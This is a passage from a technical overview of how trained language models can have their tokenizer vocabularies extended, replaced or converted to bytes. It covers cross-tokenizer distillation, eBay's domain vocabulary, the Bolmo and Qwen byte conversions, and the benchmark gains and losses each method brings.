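The loss compares probabilities by rank, regardless of which tokens they belong to. If the teacher gives "2" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives "%" the same probability, that pair adds nothing to the loss. The hybrid method GOLD compares shared tokens directly and uses ranks only for the rest. Sreenivas and colleagues show that this direct comparison pushes down the probability of all unshared tokens. Their own method maps each student token to teacher tokens with similar text. With a Qwen3 teacher, a small OLMo 2 student scored 32.8% on school mathematics with this method and 4.1% with GOLD. Pure rank matching came within 0.6 points of their method on average over five tests, so GOLD's combination of losses seems to do more harm than ranking does.

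### Approximate likelihood matching

Two tokenizers may split a text differently, but some of their token boundaries still coincide. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) presents approximate likelihood matching (ALM), which compares the probabilities that the teacher and student models assign to each stretch of text between shared boundaries. The probability of a stretch is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if the teacher gives "low" probability 0.5 and then "est·" probability 0.4, the whole word has probability p = 0.2. The student might have a single token for the word and give it probability q = 0.1.

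A full comparison would need the probability of every possible stretch of text, and there are infinitely many. ALM therefore considers only two outcomes, this stretch or anything else. In its simplest form, the loss is

loss = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With base-2 logarithms, the loss in the example is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.17) = 0.064 bits. The loss is zero when the student also gives the word a probability of 0.2.

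A match can still be misleading, because the same stretch of text can leave different continuations open in the two models. After the teacher generates "low", the word may still become "lowest". The student has a single token for "lowest", so generating "low" already excludes that word. ALM corrects for this by multiplying each probability by the chance that the next token starts with a boundary such as a space.

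Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti moved two instruction-tuned models to Qwen2's tokenizer, training on about 0.6 billion tokens. They wanted to let different models share a vocabulary, and they don't report token savings.

| Average of seven tests | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 58.0% | 59.3% |
| Averaged embeddings, then next-token training | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| ALM | 55.1% | 58.6% |

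Llama's score on Chinese exam questions fell from 40.2% to 33.3%, a large loss that isn't apparent from its average. Its English exam score hardly changed. The repair data was mostly English, which may explain the difference. Gemma lost nine points on instruction following, while Llama lost almost none.

Because the two converted models and a small Qwen model shared a vocabulary, the researchers could average their predictions. The combination scored 60.8%, better than any of the three alone. But the three models have 7.2 billion parameters in total, and a single Llama model of about that size scored 66.5%.

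ALM passes on less information than ordinary distillation. As *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) points out, its target for each stretch is one number, which doesn't show the student which other tokens would have been plausible. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) shows how to calculate exact probabilities with little extra computation when the new vocabulary is a subset of the old one, as it is after pruning. For other vocabularies, the exact method takes more time and memory, so the paper also offers a fast approximation.

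### Comparing the models byte by byte

*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (Singh, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts the teacher's predictions to bytes, which all tokenizers have in common. Suppose the teacher's next token is "low" with probability 0.5, "lie" with 0.1 or "new" with 0.4. The first byte is then "l" with probability 0.6 and "n" with 0.4. If it is "l", the second is "o" with probability 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. An exact calculation adds up the probabilities of all token sequences that fit the bytes so far, but the researchers use a fast approximation that follows only the most probable sequences.

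The student gets a temporary extra output layer that predicts up to ten bytes at each token position. The loss for each token has three parts:

loss = token loss + average over the token's bytes of (byte loss + Σ_b P(b) × log(P(b)/Q(b)))

Here P(b) and Q(b) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for byte value b. The first two parts train the student to predict the actual text, and the last makes it match the teacher. After training, the developer removes the extra layer, which leaves an ordinary model with the new vocabulary.

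Singh and colleagues also moved Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen2's tokenizer, and they don't report token savings here either. The average score on six of the seven tests fell from 56.4% to 53.8%, while the score on the seventh, instruction following, fell from 66.3% to 30.6%. Their own run of ALM with next-token training scored 58.5% on that test.

The training setup may matter as much as the loss function. Plain next-token training lowered this Llama model's instruction-following score by 11 points in the ALM experiments and by 40 points in those of Singh and colleagues, although both used the same training dataset. No method scored best on every test, and Singh and colleagues call distillation between tokenizers an open problem.

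### What comes back, and at what cost

Retrofitting a new vocabulary takes very little data compared with pretraining. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 19,000 times the 800 million that ZeTT used for further training and about 62,000 times MATT's 240 million. Most methods also run the original model to provide targets, which adds computation, but the total is still far below that of pretraining. Minixhofer and colleagues report that earlier replacements typically needed hundreds of billions of tokens.

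Multiple-choice accuracy recovers best, because the model only has to understand the new tokens and choose among a few answers. When writing, it must give the right new token a high probability at every step, out of a hundred thousand or more. A developer who checks only multiple-choice scores could miss most of the damage. The studies also don't measure refusals, which may weaken even when other scores recover.

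A new vocabulary can also make a model worse at conversation. Minixhofer and colleagues applied the hypernetwork trained for Mistral-7B to the chat version of the same model. Another language model scored the chat model on a ten-point scale. Its score fell from 7.33 to 6.56 and recovered to only 6.82 with further training.

The largest model in these experiments has 12 billion parameters. MATT worked better on that model than on the smaller ones, but the languages and the number of new tokens also differed, so we can't infer from this how a frontier model would respond.

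When an open-weight model already knows a language but its inherited tokenizer splits that language into too many tokens, changing the vocabulary is a good way to fix the problem. Adding tokens is safer than replacing the whole vocabulary because text in other languages is still tokenized almost the same way. Full replacement makes sense mainly when several models need to share a vocabulary.

### A domain vocabulary at eBay

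The clearest commercial example comes from eBay. In *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment*, Herold, Kozielski and colleagues (2025) took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that eBay had already trained on e-commerce data and added 30,000 tokens for brand names, product terms and similar text. They initialized the new embedding rows from averages of existing ones, then trained the whole model for 10,000 steps.

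Quality barely changed. The average on eBay's English tasks went from 60.5 to 60.1, and on its tasks in other languages from 47.9 to 47.6. For texts of at least 15 words, the model used the new tokens instead of the old pieces about 98% of the time, so both replies and prompts took fewer tokens.

Some tasks took 20% fewer tokens. With that reduction, one GPU handled 21% more requests of 300 words and 29% more requests of 3,000 words. The larger matrices made each step only 1% slower. Across all tasks, however, the researchers expected an average speed-up of 8%.

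Training used 480 H100 chips for less than a day, or at most 11,520 chip-hours. An 8% speed-up cuts serving time by about 7.4%, so a company would save as much compute as the training used after roughly 155,000 chip-hours of serving, equivalent to 18 chips running for a year. A large online marketplace can easily reach that volume, but a small firm may not. Methods that need less compute, such as Token Distillation, would lower the threshold if they preserved quality equally well.

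### Have frontier developers done this?

OpenAI added tokens to trained models when it built Codex in 2021. It took trained GPT-3 models, added the 24 entries for runs of spaces, and then trained the models further on code. The change was small and mostly affected how program layout was tokenized.

No frontier developer has publicly confirmed releasing a model whose whole vocabulary it replaced after pretraining. Claude Opus 4.7 may be one, but a new base model would explain its new tokenizer at least as well. A company that regularly pretrains new models can avoid the losses from retrofitting by changing the vocabulary when it pretrains the next one, so retrofitting is most useful to people adapting models that others trained.

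## Can a trained model be converted to read bytes?

A developer can convert a trained subword model into one that reads and writes bytes, a process called byteification, and keep most of its ability. The converted models lose a few points on many ordinary benchmarks and more on some. They also either run several times slower or group bytes into longer units, which brings back something like a tokenizer.

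### What bytes remove and what UTF-8 keeps

A byte model needs only 256 tokens for text, plus a few special tokens. Nobody has to choose the byte tokens, and they don't go out of date, because the same 256 bytes can spell any new name. The model can't inherit tokens for Chinese spam phrases, and it can't receive text in a non-canonical segmentation, because each string of characters has only one UTF-8 encoding.

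However, UTF-8 is itself a fixed choice. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that "tokenizer-free" is the wrong name for byte models, since UTF-8 acts as the tokenizer. It favours Latin script, whose unaccented letters take one byte each. Based on the FLORES counts by Petrov and colleagues, Burmese text takes about 3.5 times as many bytes as English (1.24 × 2.8). That is a much smaller gap than with GPT-4's vocabulary, where Burmese takes 11.70 times as many tokens as English.

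Switching to bytes can increase a language's disadvantage relative to English if the tokenizer's vocabulary already covers that language well. Hindi averages 2.51 bytes per character and English 1.01. If a Hindi translation has about as many characters as the English original, it takes about 2.5 times as many bytes. On o200k_base, Hindi takes 1.57 times as many tokens as English.

Byte models come in two designs. A flat model runs all its layers once for every byte. A hierarchical model groups neighbouring bytes into patches and runs its large main network only once per patch.

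### Bolmo groups bytes into patches

Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, into Bolmo 7B, a hierarchical model that processes text in five steps.

1. Each byte gets an embedding. Bolmo adds the old embedding of the longest subword token that ends at that byte.
2. A small recurrent network, the local encoder, adds information from earlier bytes.
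3. A boundary predictor decides where each patch ends.
4. The vector at the last byte of each patch passes through Olmo 3's main layers, which do most of the computation.
5. A second small network, the local decoder, combines the result with the byte vectors and predicts the next byte.

The boundary predictor compares the vectors of two neighbouring bytes after multiplying each by a learned matrix. If a and b are the results for the current and the next byte, then

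boundary score = (1 − cosine similarity of a and b) / 2

A patch ends wherever the score exceeds a threshold. The predictor looks one byte ahead because a subword tokenizer also uses later text to place its boundaries. For example, the toy vocabulary from the explanation of BPE keeps "newest" whole but cuts "newer" after "new". One extra byte can't distinguish these two words, since both have an "e" after "new". On ordinary text, though, the predictor matches the original tokenizer at over 99% of positions.

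When Bolmo generates text, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so the decoder predicts each byte together with whether a patch ends after it. This gives 512 possible outputs instead of 256.

Training has two stages. In the first, which uses 9.8 billion tokens of text, Olmo 3's main layers stay frozen while the new parts learn to imitate what they replace. The boundary predictor copies the old tokenizer's cuts. The encoder learns to produce patch vectors that have the same effect on the first four main layers as the old embeddings did. The decoder learns to give each patch the same probability that Olmo 3 gave the corresponding token:

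p("low") = p(l) × p(o) × p(w, and the patch ends)

The last factor distinguishes the token "low" from the beginning of a longer token, so the two models' probabilities are directly comparable. Approximate likelihood matching, which distills between models with different subword vocabularies, has to estimate this factor.

The second stage trains all the weights together on 39.3 billion tokens to predict the next byte and the patch boundaries. Minixhofer and colleagues say this is less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

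### What Bolmo gained and lost

Further training can change a model's scores even without a conversion. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore also trained an unconverted Olmo 3 on the same data for 39.3 billion tokens. About 0.04% of the data consisted of exercises in which the model had to spell words, reverse them or swap their letters. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Tasks | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with the same further training | Bolmo |
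|---|---|---|---|
| Character manipulation | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Other question answering | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

The middle column is the fairer baseline. Compared with it, Bolmo scores less than one point lower in mathematics and in each kind of question answering. Most of the drop in mathematics came from the further training, which the unconverted model also received.

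Most of the gain on character tasks came from the exercises too. They raised the subword model's score by 15 points, and the conversion to bytes added 4 more. The gain in code depends on how many attempts the model gets. On HumanEval's Python problems, Bolmo solved 74.7% at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 71.1% for the original Olmo 3. On a single attempt, Bolmo's success rate was 40.6%, and Olmo 3's was 49.0%.

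For a single user, Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second and Olmo 3 about 150. A developer can speed Bolmo up by training it to use longer patches, though quality gradually declines, and it becomes faster than Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch. Longer tokens can speed up a subword model only so much, because they require a larger vocabulary, and scoring that vocabulary eventually takes most of the computation. Serving many users at once is harder with patches, because texts with the same number of bytes can have different numbers of patches.

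### A 27-billion-parameter model without patches

Zhang and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B into a flat byte model in November 2026. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, made up of the 256 bytes and 128 special or reserved tokens. The original tokenizer builds every token from single bytes, so the model already had an embedding row for each byte. They started from those rows and all the weights outside the two vocabulary matrices, and deleted the rest of both matrices.

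The cut-down model could hardly predict text before further training. Its error on English text was 4.43 bits per byte, compared with 0.59 for the original. English recovered within the first 100 training steps, but Chinese took most of the training to recover. In the original model, 99.4% of Chinese characters never passed through the single-byte tokens, so the converted model had to learn how three bytes spell each character.

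The training therefore started with spelling. In the first stage, the model trained on dialogues built around 12,126 Chinese characters and a dictionary of words, mixed with general conversation. After this stage it could read Chinese, but when asked for the Chinese names of 12 English technical terms, it got none right. It got all 12 right after the second stage, which added Wikipedia articles.

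The original Qwen model generated all the answers in the training dialogues. In pilot experiments on another model, training on answers from other sources had lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 points, regardless of the answers' quality.

The conversion took about 1,430 GPU-hours on H200 chips, and generating the dialogues took at least 760 more. The researchers roughly estimate that the computation was of the same order as Bolmo's. Bolmo read about 30 times as much text, but its main network is smaller and runs once per patch instead of once per byte.

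The table compares the two versions of Qwen, with and without reasoning before the answer. Scores are in percent.

| Test | Original, reasoning | Bytes, reasoning | Original, no reasoning | Bytes, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 94.0 | 95.4 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| HumanEval+, Python exercises | 90.2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 90.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 80.1 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 78.1 |
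| GSM8K, school mathematics | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exams | 89.9 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 83.4 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 87.8 | 88.2 | 81.9 | 76.2 |

The differences on the first three tests and on GSM8K without reasoning are within the margin of error, but real differences are still possible. HumanEval+, for example, has only 164 tasks, and its interval without reasoning runs from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 1.8. The clear losses are 4.0 points on GSM8K with reasoning and about 4.5 on C-Eval in both modes. Without reasoning, the model also lost 4 to 6 points on IFEval, depending on the scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested one model once, so another run could give somewhat different results.

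### Letters gained, characters forgotten

Without reasoning, the byte version did better than the original on character tasks. It scored 84.0%, compared with 75.2%, on CUTE, an English test of tasks such as inserting and swapping letters, and 93.9%, compared with 81.6%, on a Chinese counterpart. When both models reasoned first, the gap on CUTE almost closed, with 91.2% for the byte version and 89.4% for the original. The main benefit of bytes is that the model doesn't have to spell words out before working on them.

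The byte version also lost knowledge of Chinese characters. Accuracy at picking a character with the same pronunciation fell from 96.5% to 57.5%, and accuracy at counting strokes fell from 63.0% to 47.0%. Reasoning didn't restore the ability to count strokes: with it, the byte version scored 34% and the original 69%. The original had one embedding row for most characters, where it could store such facts, while the byte version has to derive those facts from the three bytes that encode each character.

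The damage was worse in languages missing from the further training, which used only Chinese and English. Zhang and colleagues gave both models three small tasks in each of 22 languages. Without reasoning, the original wrote acceptable text in 21 of them and the byte version in 11. In Greek, Korean, Thai and the Indian languages, the byte version repeated itself or produced nonsense, and it answered in Hindi that the capital of India is "Hindi". It could still copy a sentence correctly in all 22 languages, so the bytes weren't the problem. More training text in those languages would probably help, but nobody has tested how much it would take.

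### A quarter of the speed

Both versions of Qwen take about the same time per step, but a byte holds much less text than a token. For a single user on the same chip, the original generated 33.1 Chinese characters per second and the byte version 7.7. In English, the rates were 115.4 and 24.3 characters per second.

A draft component that guesses several bytes ahead recovers part of the lost speed. The later bytes of a Chinese character are easy to guess from the first. The component made the model 3.3 times as fast for one user and 1.8 times as fast for 16 simultaneous users, but those measurements come from different hardware. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one user would get 70% to 80% of the original speed and 16 users about 40%.

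Flat byte models also need new safeguards for generating text. They generate each Chinese character as three separately chosen bytes, so random sampling can produce the wrong character or invalid text. Software can block invalid bytes, but not a valid byte that produces the wrong character. The usual penalty on tokens that have already appeared doesn't stop repetition, because nearly every common byte appears within a few steps. In one check, 46% of the byte model's answers contained repeated passages, compared with 6% for a commercial model. Extra training nearly eliminated faulty answers, but largely because the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered.

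### Distillation into a hierarchical byte model

In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) also convert subword models into models with patches, but they train the parts one after another. Their student model is based on H-Net, a hierarchical design with learned boundaries, and takes its main layers from the teacher.

1. The byte encoder learns to reproduce the teacher's embedding at the last byte of each token.
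2. The encoder and main layers learn to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, using the teacher's own token boundaries.
3. The boundary predictor learns to copy those boundaries while the other parts stay frozen.
4. A byte decoder replaces the token output. It trains alone at first and then together with the rest of the model.

The order of the steps matters. In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, skipping the first step lowered the score from 70.7% to 31.2% on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

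The whole procedure uses 125 billion bytes of text. The average over eight tests fell by 2.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 2.2 for Qwen3 4B. But those averages leave out GSM8K, where the converted Qwen model scored 53.5% and the original 84.2%. The student scored 79.6% after the second step, when it still wrote tokens and used the teacher's boundaries. Most of the drop therefore came with the learned boundaries and the switch to writing bytes. None of the eight tests in the average requires a long answer worked out step by step, so the average could easily fail to show this loss.

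Bao and colleagues also converted OLMo 2 1B, the source of the smaller Bolmo 1B, so the two conversions can be roughly compared. Across seven tests, OLMo 2 1B averaged 61.9%, Bolmo 1B 60.4% and Bao's byte model 58.1%. The two conversions used different training text, so the difference in method may not fully explain the gap between them.

### Adding the source model's later training

A developer usually converts a base model and then has to turn it into an assistant. Minixhofer and colleagues found that Bolmo can reuse post-training from Olmo 3. Bolmo's main layers have the same shape as Olmo 3's, so every weight has a counterpart. For each one, they add the change that post-training made:

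new Bolmo weight = Bolmo weight + (post-trained Olmo 3 weight − base Olmo 3 weight)

If post-training raised an Olmo 3 weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the same 0.03 is added to Bolmo's version of that weight, taking it from 0.48 to 0.51. This takes no training, and it raised Bolmo's IFEval score from 31.1% to 67.4%, slightly above the 66.9% of the post-trained Olmo 3. Minixhofer and colleagues don't report whether refusals carry over as well.

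The method can't update Bolmo's encoder and decoder, which have no counterpart in Olmo 3. It therefore fails if post-training changed the embeddings and the main layers came to depend on those changes. A developer can check for this before converting anything by putting the base model's embeddings back into the post-trained model. If that model's predictions get much worse, adding the weight differences to the byte model will probably fail.

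Many, but not all, of the models Minixhofer and colleagues checked passed this test. Larger models tended to do slightly better. The Olmo 3 versions trained directly with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, passed almost perfectly, perhaps because that training changes the weights less. The successful merge used one of these versions, so it was a favourable case.

### Byte probabilities from an unchanged model

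Some uses need only byte-level predictions, which can be calculated from a subword model without converting it. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* both do this using all the token sequences that fit the text so far.

Suppose the prompt is again the unfinished "newes" and only two sequences fit. The model gives "newest·" a probability of 0.09 and "new" followed by "es" a probability of 0.01. The next byte is then "t" with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90%.

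Byte probabilities also let a developer average the predictions of models with different vocabularies. But each model still reads subword tokens, so its token premiums, its under-trained tokens and the amount of text that fits in its context stay the same.

### Are patches worth having?

Patches save computation but weaken some of the character skills that bytes are meant to provide. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained small English models from scratch with patches that end at spaces. The table shows their 24-layer models. Each score is the average for two versions of the model, one trained further on CUTE exercises alone and one on ordinary text with 1% exercises.

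| Design | CUTE score | Writing speed relative to pure bytes |
|---|---|---|
| All layers read bytes | 76.6% | 1.00 |
| Layers alternate, 12 of 24 read words | 69.5% | 1.45 |
| Layers alternate, 18 of 24 read words | 68.1% | 1.87 |
| Closest to Bolmo, 18 of 24 read words | 54.9% | 1.87 |
| Subword model | 39.7% | 3.62 |

The design closest to Bolmo scored 92.0% after training on the exercises alone, so it can learn them. When the training data was ordinary text with only 1% exercises mixed in, it scored 17.8% and the pure byte model scored 55.8%. Alternating the layers gives much better results at the same speed, but this would be hard to fit around the unbroken stack of main layers in an existing subword model.

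*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared flat byte models with subword models, training both from scratch. The byte models predicted text better when both had the same number of parameters, but the subword models always did better when both used the same amount of training computation. Running each subword model's layers four times closed most of the gap at equal size, so much of the byte models' advantage comes from extra computation. Extra computation doesn't explain their character skills as easily. At 3 billion parameters, the byte model scored 99.9% on CUTE, which tests those skills, and the ordinary subword model scored 80.8%.

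### Do bytes end tokenizer inheritance?

A flat byte model nearly ends the carryover of tokenizer choices. The next developer can reuse the weights without inheriting a merge list, and can add a language without adding embedding rows. The developer still inherits UTF-8, with its bias towards Latin script, and whatever the model learned or forgot during the conversion.

Patches weaken this argument because a learned boundary predictor is a kind of tokenizer. Bolmo's predictor learned its boundaries from the source model's tokenizer, and Bolmo still stores the old subword embeddings. The source model for Bolmo 1B, OLMo 2, took its vocabulary from cl100k_base, which OpenAI released in 2022, so Bolmo 1B's patch boundaries derive from that vocabulary. The inherited choices are now stored in the weights instead of a published list, which makes them harder to inspect.

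Copying a tokenizer's boundaries can also copy its weaknesses. Bao and colleagues found that their predictor almost always ended a patch just before a space, so if someone types a space between all the letters, the model cuts the text into single letters. On a test with several kinds of altered text, the converted Qwen3 4B kept 53% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 68% for the subword original. Penalising boundaries at spaces made a Llama student less sensitive to such changes, but its accuracy on normal text fell from 72.9% to 58.5%.

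Learned boundaries are still easier to change than a vocabulary. Minixhofer and colleagues lengthened Bolmo's patches by training it on different boundaries, without adding embedding rows. Developers may not need to supply boundaries. Wang and colleagues found that the middle layers of a flat byte model gather information at the ends of word-like segments, even in text without spaces. Without retraining the model, they could run 7 of its 28 layers on a sequence shortened to about a quarter of its length, and performance hardly changed. The same change greatly reduced the subword model's performance at almost any depth.

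Cost is the main obstacle to flat byte models. The converted Qwen model has a fifth of the original's throughput when serving 16 users, so a provider would need about five times as many chips to generate the same amount of Chinese text. With the draft component, the provider would still need about two and a half times as many.
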